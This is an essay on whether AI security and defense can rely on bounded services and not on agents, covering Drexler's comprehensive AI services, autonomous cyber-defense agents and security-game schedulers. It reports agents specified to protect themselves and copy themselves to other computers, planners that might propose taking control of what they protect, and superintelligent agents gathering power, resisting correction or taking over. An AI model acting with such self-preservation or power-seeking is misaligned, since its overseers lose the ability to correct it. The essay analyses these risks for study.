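# Whether security and defense can be carried out by bounded AI services without agency

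## What would it mean to defend with bounded services?

Developers can build AI tools that each do a limited job on request, such as translating a letter or checking a file for malicious code. They can also build agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions for their expected effect on the world. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about agents, because one that was far more capable than its owners and pursued a goal they did not share might resist correction and gather power to reach it. Some researchers therefore hope to get the benefits of advanced AI from limited tools alone. Security and defense are a difficult test of that hope because burglars, hackers and hostile armies watch the defense and work around it, and because guarding something has no natural finishing point.

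### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, worked out the hope in detail. Drexler started from what AI companies already offered, such as image recognition, speech recognition, internet search and translation, and called these services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The term covers any system that performs such a task, whether it contains a neural network, a list of rules or even a small agent. Drexler was arguing against the view that progress in AI leads to a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a machine that improves itself until it surpasses humanity and then acts on the world as one mind.

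Separate AI services could together amount to general intelligence if they included the service of developing new services. Building an AI system consists of many technical tasks, such as designing the network, choosing a training method and testing the result. Developers already automate some of these, and if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the rest. A client who needs something that no existing service provides could then ask for it, and the development services would design, train and test a new one. Drexler calls the limit of this process comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The collection of services is general as a whole, and no single service has to do everything or rewrite itself. Some of the products would be agents, since people will want things like self-driving cars, but on Drexler's account agents do not drive the progress.

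Separating development from use lets a defense adapt even when the deployed software does not learn while in use. A released AI system can be a fixed piece of software, while a central process gathers experience from many copies and issues an upgrade. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars. Traditional antivirus software works in much the same way. The vendor collects samples from many customers, works out in its laboratory how to recognize a new virus, and sends every customer's scanner a longer list of viruses to detect.

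Translation is the best example of how much a service might know. A translation system converts one string of characters into another, and the episode ends. A good translation of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well requires an understanding of human motives. Google's neural translators, which Drexler discusses, learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Even if developers improved such a system until it knew more about the world than any person does, it would still only turn one text into another. The task doesn't reward planning beyond the current episode, and training for both quality and computational efficiency would tend to remove computation that served any other purpose. Wide knowledge is therefore compatible with a limited, episodic task. Drexler grants that it is an open question how many other tasks resemble translation in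 this respect.

A narrow subject is not enough to make a task safe, though. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that surviving, keeping the goal intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources are useful for a wide range of final goals. Drexler accepts this for goals that reach indefinitely into the future, but argues that such pursuits waste effort when a task has a deadline and a budget. For example, planning to seize a power station would not help a chess program limited to three minutes and one processor.

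The bounds on a service matter more than its subject. A bounded service is one whose designers limit its task, running time, resources and permitted actions in advance. Drexler refers to bounded results, resources and time. Defense gives a reason to list permitted actions separately, because a program that controls a weapon or a firewall can do serious harm within a second using very little computing power.

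### Four properties inside the word "agency"

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk about the report of the same name, Drexler conceded that researchers have no sharp definition of an agent. His own rough test was whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans to some extent, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car passes this test, and so would many systems that carry out military tactics at machine speed, even though each would pursue a bounded task. Asking whether a system is a service or an agent is therefore a badly formed question, because it can be both. A defender needs to know which features create the danger, and the word "agency" ordinarily combines at least four of them.

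Breadth of task is the range of jobs a system may have to do. Length of operation is how long it runs before it stops. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it selects and changes its actions to bring about a particular outcome. Standing authority is permission to act that stays in force without renewed human approval. Four familiar or easily imagined kinds of defender have these properties to quite different degrees.

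| Defender | Breadth of task | Length of operation | Goal-directedness | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus scanner that checks files against a list | Narrow | Years | Very low | May quarantine files |
| Program that writes a guards' rota | Narrow | Minutes, once a week | Moderate, and only while it computes | None |
| Automatic gun that shoots down missiles | Narrow | Seconds per engagement | High during the engagement | Lethal force within set limits |
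| General cyber agent | Wide | Weeks or more | High | Whatever its operator grants |

The scanner runs for years and has real power over its owner's files, but it hardly pursues any outcome. If a virus isn't on its list, the scanner passes the file and moves on to the next. The gun's controller is purely goal-directed during an engagement and keeps correcting the aim until the target is gone, but the gun has no other job and no plan for the next day. The gun is confined by an envelope, meaning the stated limits (targets, place, time, actions) within which an automatic system may act without human approval.

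The rota program may calculate how a thief would respond to every possible schedule and pick the one that leaves him the least to gain. This involves reasoning about an adversary, and some of that reasoning may be very clever, but the program only produces a schedule, which a supervisor can reject.

Suppose a company tells the cyber agent to keep its network secure. The task is broad, the work is long, and the agent chooses its own steps. The company decides separately how much authority to give it. The company can let the agent read logs and draft recommendations, or give it the administrators' passwords, and can switch it off after ten minutes.

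In practice, the properties tend to occur together. The wider a task is, the harder it is to write down the steps in advance, and the more tempting it is to state a goal and let the system find the steps. When the work takes weeks, having a person approve each action becomes tiresome. These are pressures of convenience and cost, and they do not show that one property entails another. For example, proving that a defender must run day and night does not show that it needs a wide task or the freedom to decide how to act.

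### Drexler's defensive scheme

A world that relies on AI services would still need defending. Drexler expects these services to make AGI agents unnecessary but also easier to build, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. He also says that services could strengthen people with bad intentions. The threats therefore include both human attackers and rogue AI, meaning AI systems outside anyone's control. Section 32 of his report sketches a defense against superintelligent agents whose goals conflict with human ones. It assumes that very capable services will, or readily could, come before very capable agents, giving defenders a head start.

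They would first use the head start for a design contest. AI systems on a "red team" devise attacks and systems on a "blue team" devise defenses, as human teams already do in security exercises. The contest is deliberately unfair because its purpose is to find the conditions under which defense succeeds with an ample margin. The simulated physics favors the attackers, which could mean, for instance, assuming that a weapon of doubtful feasibility works. The defenders get an enormous advantage in quantity. Drexler notes that a thorough contest would need a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least at the level of designs. The contestants would have to know roughly everything that anyone could build, which is an extraordinary requirement. The margin of safety covers only the attacks that the contest finds and close variants of them.

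Before the threat appears, the defenders install the designs that survived the contest and equip them with more physical and computing resources than they should need. Drexler presents this as a case of differential technology development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

From then on, the defenders monitor untrusted actors closely enough to place a reliable upper limit on what any of them could physically do. This reduces the need to infer their intentions. For example, an inspector can estimate how many missiles a factory could produce in a year by looking at its machines and metal deliveries. The limit also has to be reasonably tight, because overly cautious estimates would make ordinary workshops look like weapons factories.

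Physical countermeasures are the last part of the scheme. When monitoring detects a growing threat, the security services use ample resources to forestall it, following plans the blue team made beforehand. Crude measures might mean forceful intervention or strict limits on what everybody may own. Drexler supposes that better design would permit milder measures that defenders could adapt to the situation and to what people will accept.

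Drexler argues that defending with bounded services could produce an "AI-stable world", in which people are physically secure whatever hostile or unaligned actors want, without anyone first having to solve the problem of giving a superintelligent agent the right values. His argument depends on superiority being relative. In Bostrom's usage, an agent has a "superpower" in a field such as strategy or hacking only if its abilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. An attacker of superhuman skill who meets defenders of equal skill and greater resources therefore has no superpower. For hacking, Drexler points to seL4, an operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of security, and concludes that practical systems can already be guaranteed unhackable. That is too strong if it refers to whole computer systems, because such proofs cover only the properties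 they state and assume that the hardware behaves as expected. The point about superpowers is sound, but it shows only that a prepared world could withstand a superintelligent attacker. Whether the world will be prepared remains an open question.

It is less clear that the scheme consists of bounded services. The contest ends with a design and deployment ends with an installation, so both fit the definition well enough. But Drexler calls surveillance and countermeasures "ongoing". One could divide them into episodes. For example, a day's images could yield one estimate of one actor's capabilities, and an estimate above some threshold could go to officials who may authorize one measure. Each service would then have a deadline and a budget, but the defensive organization made up of services, rules and people would have neither. It would run without end, cover every field in which a physical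 threat might arise, hold the means of force, and work toward one outcome throughout. Judged by the four properties, the organization looks a good deal like an agent.

Drexler replies to this elsewhere in his report. An economy as a whole tends to preserve itself and acquire resources because of many local incentives, without having a will. He calls such tendencies tropisms and denies that a diffuse system that shows them is equivalent to a willful agent. This seems right about economies. But he also warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behavior, and that no bright line separates agents from non-agents. The comparison with an economy therefore can't settle whether a security system would be a willful agent, since people would build it around a single purpose. Much depends on who sets that purpose and who can withdraw the system's authority. Drexler expects people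 to keep making the strategic decisions even where machines make the fast tactical ones.

Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and openly sets aside the politics, the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of what people perceive, want and do. He leaves open what policies the security services would enforce, what constitutional order would support them, how different systems of law could coexist under them, and how powerful and cautious governments would come to agree to any of it. These are large omissions, and the last weakens his case. He objects to the rival plan, in which a single well-meaning AGI agent takes charge of the world, partly because powerful actors would try to stop it before it succeeded. They might also try to stop a worldwide system of surveillance and physical enforcement. Drexler himself describes the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations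 alarm its neighbors because they can also serve for attack. He stipulates that his services be impartial and genuinely defensive, but does not say how a suspicious neighbor would verify this. In his talk, he openly presented the claim as an assertion, saying "I will assert" that security systems could someday be "both benign and effective, and therefore stabilizing".

### After large language models

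Soon after the report came out, a single large language model, trained on huge bodies of text, could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized jobs. When he reviewed the report after GPT-4's release, he judged that its abstract model still fitted the facts well, because developers adapt general models to focused roles by prompting and further training. But he conceded that general agents seemed more directly achievable than he had thought, and likely to be developed. He thought the breadth of a single system weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be needlessly complex, though not decisively. He also acknowledged that a model with no goals of its own could readily play the role of an agent with goals, and even propose plans for world conquest if prompted to.

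Drexler still holds his main position. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that structured workflows can steer superintelligent-level capabilities without autonomous agents. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, his newsletter on AI research, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that humanity would first meet powerful AI as a crowd of interacting services. If Clark is right, this supports Drexler's description of how AI arrives much more than his plan for defense.

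Drexler's review did not discuss that plan, since he skipped section 32 and its neighbors as too forward-looking or outside his focus. He returned to surveillance in July 2024, when *Security without dystopia* (Drexler 2024) proposed "structured transparency", in which agreed rules govern who may see which information, and for what purpose. This addresses the fear of abuse but does not restore the defenders' head start. The defensive scheme needs an interval in which the defenders have powerful services and nobody yet has a powerful hostile agent, but a general model can serve as either one, depending on how someone prompts it and what tools they connect to it. The interval may therefore be much shorter than the 2019 report assumed, and possibly too short for a contest meant to examine nearly everything that anyone could build.

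## Why might an intelligent attacker force the defender to become an agent?

A head start helps defenders only if bounded services can do the defending. The best reason to doubt that they can is that an intelligent attacker studies the defense and looks for a way around it. The strongest form of this argument has five premises.

1. To stop a capable attacker, a defender needs a model that predicts what the attacker will try and how it will react to countermeasures.
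2. An attack can come at any time, so the defender has to keep running.
3. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the defender has to adapt.
4. Attackers choose the field in which the defense is weakest, so the defender has to cover every field.
5. Nobody can write down in advance the steps of such a long, varied and changeable job, so the defender has to pursue an outcome and find the steps itself.

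It seems to follow that the defender must be broad, long-running, adaptive and goal-directed, which is to say an agent.

A bank that wants to stop thieves from emptying its customers' accounts has to anticipate how they will react to its rules. If it blocks transfers above $10,000, thieves will send $9,900. They also work on public holidays, so the bank needs constant protection. Fixed rules become outdated because thieves drop a trick once the bank has learned to spot it, and if the website becomes too hard to attack, they telephone customers and ask for their passwords. These pressures make it tempting to tell an AI system to keep the money safe and let it decide how.

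### Two theorems from cybernetics

Two theorems from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seem to support the argument. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated one of them, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. He imagined a game in which one player, in this case the attacker, picks a row of a table. The other player, the defender, sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

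Suppose the attacker has 12 moves, the defender has 3 responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each outcome then appears at most three times in the table, so the defender can produce it against at most three of the attacker's moves. Across all 12 moves, there must be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the defender plays.

For example, suppose a saboteur can leave a valve at any of 12 positions around a dial, numbered 0 to 11, and an operator can turn it back by zero, one or two positions. The operator can always bring the valve to 0, 3, 6 or 9, but would need 12 different responses to always bring it to 0.

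The reference article *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive protection absorbs. Variety is measured on a logarithmic scale here, so subtraction replaces division. The saboteur's 12 attacks have about 3.58 bits of variety and the operator's three responses have about 1.58, so without passive protection at least 2 bits remain, or four outcomes. A barrier that reduced the 12 attacks to three groups of four equivalent attacks would absorb those 2 bits, and three responses could then be enough.

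The law limits a simple defender facing an inventive attacker only when the condition on the columns holds, and in defense it often fails. Unplugging a computer from the network, for example, stops a dozen different programs from sending out stolen files, with the same result each time. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of building a good controller. The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how harmful they are, so all four of the remaining valve positions might be harmless. A defender who does need 12 responses can satisfy the law with a printed list of them.

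Roger Conant and Ashby proved the good regulator theorem in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which sounds like the premise that a defender must model the attacker. In their setup, a regulator observes the state of a system and picks a response, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same state. They call this function from states to responses a model.

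The proof depends on the fact that randomizing between different outcomes never makes the result more predictable. Suppose a system is in each of two states half the time. In one state the outcome is always A, and in the other the regulator can produce either A or B. If it chooses by tossing a coin, A occurs three-quarters of the time and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits, whereas if it always produces A, the entropy is zero. Where two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them, so the simplest version has a single response for each state.

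This is a very thin sense of "model". A card taped beside the valve, listing the right turn for each position, would count, although it predicts nothing and represents nobody's plans. The function may even give the same response to every state of the system, like a door that stays locked whoever approaches, provided that locking it is the best response to everyone. The theorem also equates good regulation with predictability, so a thermostat that reliably keeps a bedroom at 50 degrees Celsius is a perfect regulator. Finally, the theorem assumes that the regulator can observe the state of the system, which is often the hard part for a defender. Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore does not prove that defenders need to predict what attackers will do, although they may well need to.

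### A defender that nobody can reach

Military engineers have reached the same conclusion for practical reasons. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) describes a NATO research group in which scientists from 11 countries worked between 2016 and 2019 on the design of an "autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agent", a program that runs on the computers of a military vehicle or drone and fights malicious software there.

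Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, assume that enemy malware will get into military vehicles. They also assume that experts at a distant center can't help, because the enemy may be jamming the radio or the vehicle may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Soldiers on board have neither the skill nor the time to fight the malware, and a drone has no one on board. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, extends the argument to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. Experts are scarce, sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking the link to the center, and a hijacked car at high speed needs a response within seconds. Kott concludes that the agent's autonomy is "a necessity, not luxury".

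The required program resembles the agent that Drexler hoped to do without. It must stay on the vehicle persistently and stealthily, keep its own model of its surroundings, make plans that the enemy won't find obvious, learn while in operation, and delete software without asking. It must also reason about a thinking adversary and protect itself from destruction. The specification therefore explicitly requires self-preservation, which Bostrom feared would emerge from almost any goal without being designed in. In exceptional circumstances, the program should be able to copy itself to another friendly computer.

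Even so, this agent is much more limited than the one in the five premises. It defends the computers of a single vehicle. It may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, and only under rules of engagement. These two restrictions amount to an envelope. Kott and colleagues also say it could be built as a "society of specialized agents", each performing one function.

The defense in their worked example requires less agency than their list of requirements calls for. A maintenance device infects a parked vehicle with malware, which starts looking for other systems to infect. The agents raise an alert when they notice an unexpected scan of the network, and another when a configuration file changes outside scheduled maintenance. The agent in the communications system then refuses all changes made without special privileges, the agents isolate their systems, and human technicians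 find the malware. Fixed rules could have done nearly everything the agents did. The example is invented, though, and cleverer malware might have waited for maintenance hours before changing anything.

Speed is a weaker reason for goal-directedness than it appears. Kott notes that when there is no time to deliberate, the agent may have to fall back on simple rules that link a condition to an action. The fastest part of the defense may therefore need the least planning, but it does need standing authority to act. Kott argues that a person who intervened in the middle of a fight would probably do harm, like a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. He would have people set the goals and constraints beforehand and revise them deliberately later. He compares the agent to a robot that "must be given a chain saw" and acknowledges that the agent might break the computer it defends.

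Kott makes a good case that a vehicle cut off from its operators needs an agent on board with the authority to act. The case is weaker for a bank with working telephones, since Kott expects a remote center to be more capable than the local agent whenever the two can communicate. The evidence is also thin. When the NATO group finished, its members knew of no agent with the abilities they had specified. The prototype that Kott describes in 2023 could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action, but that doesn't establish that simpler tools would have failed.

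### Why tools might lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs almost everywhere. A tool AI only works out answers, which people then check and carry out. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, compared such a tool to Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

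Branwen's economic argument is that people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, no improvement in the trading algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast. Likewise, if a security officer needs ten minutes to approve each countermeasure, a two-minute attack will be over before the officer approves one. Branwen also describes chess matches between human-computer teams, in which the humans at first contributed most of the moves but by about 2007 were losing games through their own mistakes. He sees signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversaw American military drones into rubber stamps.

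This is a strong argument for giving the defender standing authority, but it gives little support for the other properties of an agent. A virus scanner already quarantines files without human approval, and that has not made it an agent.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to examine learns faster. Suppose a program has to locate a threshold on a scale to within one part in a thousand. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it chooses each one itself, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, and better wherever actions help, since it can always refrain from acting and so behave as a tool.

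The proof compares only performance, and it depends on assumptions that Branwen states. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must plan far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. For a defender, exploring could mean disconnecting a hospital's computers to learn what effect that has.

Most of his examples are also agents only in a very wide sense. They include neural networks that choose which part of an image to look at, how long to compute and which data to train on. A translation service can do all of this and still stop when it has translated the page. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It explored on simulated boards during development, which Drexler's separation of development from use allows.

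Even a tool might recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources will find that it is itself one of those resources, and a uniquely effective one. If asked how to protect a network, it might well propose to run the network itself. A supervisor can refuse, but Branwen observes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

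### Drexler's critics

Some defensive jobs may be impossible to learn one bounded task at a time. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post on Drexler's report, gives the example of planning a defense against nuclear attack. There are very few past cases to learn from, so the planner needs something like common sense, which people have because they understand thousands of subjects. Richard Ngo, another critic of Drexler's model, has made a similar point about chief executives. Their work plays out over years and offers few trials to learn from, so an AI that did it well would probably have learned general skills elsewhere.

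According to Alexander, Drexler answers that an AI with broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the fly can still be a service. The translation example supports the part about knowledge. Alexander also suggests that the easiest way to produce such a planner may be to let it practice in simulated worlds, which might give it agent-like drives that its designers overlook or don't mind. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims more broadly that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a defender could order a service and receive an agent, but the cause would be the training methods, not a need created by the attacker's intelligence.

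Alexander expects pressure to build agents eventually, because they would be more effective. But he also thinks that if present methods can produce superintelligent services, people could use them to deal with hostile superintelligences. He reaches no firm conclusion.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, was more concerned that an AGI agent might arrive before comprehensive services did. He thought comprehensive services were more likely than any other single forecast, but probably not more likely than all the others combined. He predicted that if researchers discovered one learning algorithm that could master everything, somebody would use it to build an AGI agent, because services would not yet have captured the economic benefits. Defenders would then face the agent without the services that were supposed to contain it.

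### The whole and its parts

The argument is weakest where it infers that a single machine must have the properties that the whole defense needs. A hospital is open day and night and treats every kind of illness, but no doctor there works around the clock or practices every specialty. Assuming that the parts must share the properties of the whole is known as the fallacy of division. A defense can likewise run forever by starting a short task every minute, and it can cover many fields by using a separate service for each. Drexler notes that specialized services can combine to provide complex ones, and that some of them may only coordinate the others.

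When defense is divided among specialists, an attacker can exploit the gaps between them. Suppose a thief tricks a clerk into revealing a password by email, uses it to order a staff badge, and walks into the vault. The email filter records one odd message, the badge office receives an ordinary request, and the guard sees a valid badge. To catch the thief, a coordinator has to connect these three events, which requires some knowledge of each area of defense.

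The coordinator therefore brings back breadth, but not necessarily the rest of agency. It could read the day's reports, list the suspicious combinations and stop. If its owners also let it lock doors, cancel badges and move guards at its own discretion, it would have most of the agency they were trying to avoid.

Having a model of the attacker is also different from having a goal. A program that predicts which houses a burglar will choose next produces a list of addresses, which would be equally useful to the police and the burglar. But it is still an open question whether predicting a planner well enough would itself involve a dangerous amount of planning.

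The premise about timing is plainly true, and a series of short tasks can satisfy it. Whether the other four hold depends on the kind of defense. Predicting the attacker may help a defender a great deal in some fields and very little in others. The number of fields open to an attacker is not fixed, since defenders can close some of them in advance. Whether anyone can write down the steps beforehand depends on how much the job varies.

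The premise about adaptation depends on the relative speed of the two sides. Suppose that attackers need *a* days to find a method that works, and that defenders then need *u* days to notice it and install a remedy. If this cycle repeats, the attackers have a working method for a fraction *u*/(*a* + *u*) of the time. With *a* = 30 and *u* = 1, that is about 3 percent. If AI lets the attackers find a new method in an hour while the defenders still take a day, it is 96 percent. The defenders would then have to install remedies faster, and beyond some point they can do so only by giving a machine standing authority to install them without human approval. Only the study of actual defenses can settle whether the machine would also need a wide task and an open-ended goal.

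## Can an attacker be modeled without building an agent?

Since 2007, security agencies have written patrol schedules using programs that model an attacker but are clearly not agents. Their model of the attacker can be as short as one line of algebra. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a far more ambitious system, a general predictor with no goals of its own that could forecast what any person or machine will do. Both are relevant to the premise that a defender has to predict the attacker.

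### Committing to a random patrol

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. In the security version, the defender commits to a randomized schedule for guards. The attacker may watch for months and learn how often guards cover each target, but he can't know where they will be on a given day. He then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for him.

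Let c(t) be the probability that guards cover target t. The attacker gets R(t) if he finds the target unguarded and P(t) if he meets a guard, so he expects

V(t) = c(t)·P(t) + (1 − c(t))·R(t).

The defender's expected result W(t) has the same form, with S(t) for a successful defense and L(t) for a successful attack:

W(t) = c(t)·S(t) + (1 − c(t))·L(t).

With m guards, the defender chooses the coverage values c(t) that maximize W(t\*), where t\* is the target with the highest V(t). Each c(t) must be between 0 and 1, and their sum can be at most m.

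Because t\* depends on the coverage, a program can take each target in turn and find the best coverage for which the attacker would choose that target. Each step is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. At the end the program prints the best schedule it found and stops.

Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two sites at a time. The attacker gains 4 at site A or 2 at site B if the site is unguarded, and loses 1 at either if the patrol is there. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol guards A with probability p and B the rest of the time, the attacker expects 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p at A and 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 at B. Guarding A more often makes A less attractive and B more so. The defender does best when the two expected gains are equal, at p = 5/8 = 0.625.

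| Patrol | Attacker expects at A | Attacker expects at B | His best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time at each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At A with probability 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Knowing the figure 0.625 does not help the attacker, because at that value both sites offer him the same expected payoff. But the guards have to draw each day's post at random and keep the result secret, because it would help him a great deal to know where the patrol will be next Tuesday.

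Some attackers strike without watching first, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises the concern that the Stackelberg model, which assumes the attacker has watched, may not suit every case. In a zero-sum game, it makes no difference whether the attacker has watched, so the patrol in the example holds him to 0.875 either way. When the two sides value the targets differently, the best schedule against an attacker who has watched may not be the best against one who hasn't.

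### Airports, ports and parks

The first deployed system of this kind was ARMOR, the Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes, which Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007. It chose the times and places of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) places ARMOR among the Bayesian versions of the game. Police can't be sure what kind of attacker they face, so in these versions the defender assigns each kind a probability and maximizes the average result.

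*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the airport police recorded significantly more seizures of firearms and drugs after ARMOR was introduced, and that their internal evaluations led them to keep using it for the next ten years. This is encouraging, but people carrying drugs through an airport are not terrorists planning an attack, and the rise in seizures might also come from more searches or more smuggling.

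The absence of attacks is even weaker evidence. Suppose an airport would suffer, on average, one attack every 50 years without ARMOR and one every 100 years with it. The chance of no attacks in ten years would then be about 82 percent without ARMOR and 90 percent with it, so a decade without attacks would be only slight evidence that ARMOR had halved the risk.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program, IRIS, since 2009 to assign armed marshals to flights. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten teams on 100 flights, too many for IRIS to compare them all, so it needed much more efficient algorithms than ARMOR's. The US Coast Guard uses PROTECT to plan patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Both programs produce schedules that people carry out.

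*Human-Agent Decision-making* says that the evaluation of these systems "could be quite limited". It reports more progress with TRUSTS, a program that schedules ticket inspections on public transport, including what it describes as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers. Fare dodgers are real adversaries and numerous enough to make the results measurable, but they are much less determined than someone who wants to blow up a ferry.

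PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, has more evidence to draw on. It plans routes for rangers in wildlife parks, where poachers lay large numbers of wire snares. Rangers record the snares they find, and the program uses these records to predict where poachers are likely to strike next. In field trials in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas the model had rated high-risk than in those it had rated low-risk. The trials tested the predictions against real attackers, but they did not establish that the patrols reduced poaching, since rangers may find more snares just by looking in better places.

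In *Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) call the deployed systems one of the most successful real-world applications of game theory. That is fair if success means that agencies adopted the programs and kept them, but no one knows how many attacks the programs prevented.

### Wrong payoffs and attackers who learn

People have to tell the program what each target is worth to the attacker, and they may be wrong. In the two-site example, suppose he really gains 4 at B instead of 2. The patrol that guards A with probability 0.625 then gives him an expected gain of 2.125 at B. A defender with the right figures would have split the patrol evenly and held him to 1.5, so the mistake raises his expected gain by 0.625.

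Small mistakes can do much more damage when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose B is crowded, so the defender would lose 20 from a successful attack there, while the attacker still gains only 2 and everything else stays the same. The defender would much rather face an attack at A. The standard solution is still to guard A with probability 0.625, the highest probability at which the attacker still finds A as attractive as B. This solution assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose the target the defender prefers, which gives an expected loss of 0.875. But if the attacker likes B even slightly more than the defender believes, he attacks B, and the expected loss rises to 12.125.

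The difficulty is general, as the title of *Pure or Unstable* (2026) suggests. Except in special cases, an optimal commitment of this sort either involves no randomizing or is unstable. A cautious defender can often gain some protection for a small increase in expected loss. Guarding A with probability 0.6 raises the expected loss from 0.875 to 1, and the attacker still prefers A unless B is worth more than about 2.33 to him.

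Attackers also make mistakes. The quantal response model, which PROTECT uses, assumes that people usually choose better targets but not always. The probability of an attack on target t is

q(t) = e^(λV(t)) / Σ e^(λV(s)),

where the sum runs over all targets s. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and the larger λ is, the more reliably he picks the best target. Against the even patrol in the example, an attacker with λ = 1 would choose A about 73 percent of the time. A later version, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces V(t) with a weighted sum of the target's coverage, reward and penalty, and researchers estimate the weights from people's past choices. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which allowing for imperfect rationality improved the defenders' results.

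A defender who exploits an attacker's mistake is exposed if the attacker stops making it. Suppose records show that attackers choose A four times out of five from habit, whatever the patrol does. Always guarding A would hold them to an average of −0.4, far better for the defender than 0.875. But once they notice that A is always guarded, they can go to B every time and gain 2.

Kar, Fang and colleagues argue in *A Game of Thrones* that existing models of human attackers serve defenders badly in repeated games, partly because they learn which targets people attacked without allowing for how the attackers adapt. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a replacement called SHARP. It accounts for whether past attacks succeeded or failed, and uses similarities between targets to predict what attackers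 will do at places they have not yet had a chance to attack. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) presents a similar change to the SUQR model for opportunistic crime, which outperformed the original version.

A scheduler can use any of these models and remain a bounded service. When attackers change their habits, somebody adds the new records and runs the program again. A more serious restriction is that people must list the targets and methods of attack beforehand, so the schedule will not cover a drone flying over the fence if nobody has thought of one.

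### A predictor without goals

A predictor with enough general knowledge might identify the drone as a possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a predictor, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and give probabilities for statements about it, but would not act. The paper suggests using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. When another system proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm under some plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was above a threshold.

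LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build the Scientist AI Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would instead learn from data that separates facts from claims. If a blogger writes that a certain lock is unbreakable, the data records only that the blogger wrote it. The Predictor would treat whether the lock is unbreakable as a hidden variable and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

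LawZero's other main requirement is consequence-invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for matching the evidence in a fixed dataset, but never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and predicts Brazil's results. He can be right every time by predicting defeat and playing badly. A crime forecaster that police rely on could also affect its own accuracy, since its forecasts influence where the police go. Under LawZero's rule, the outcomes of its forecasts could enter the data only for a later training run.

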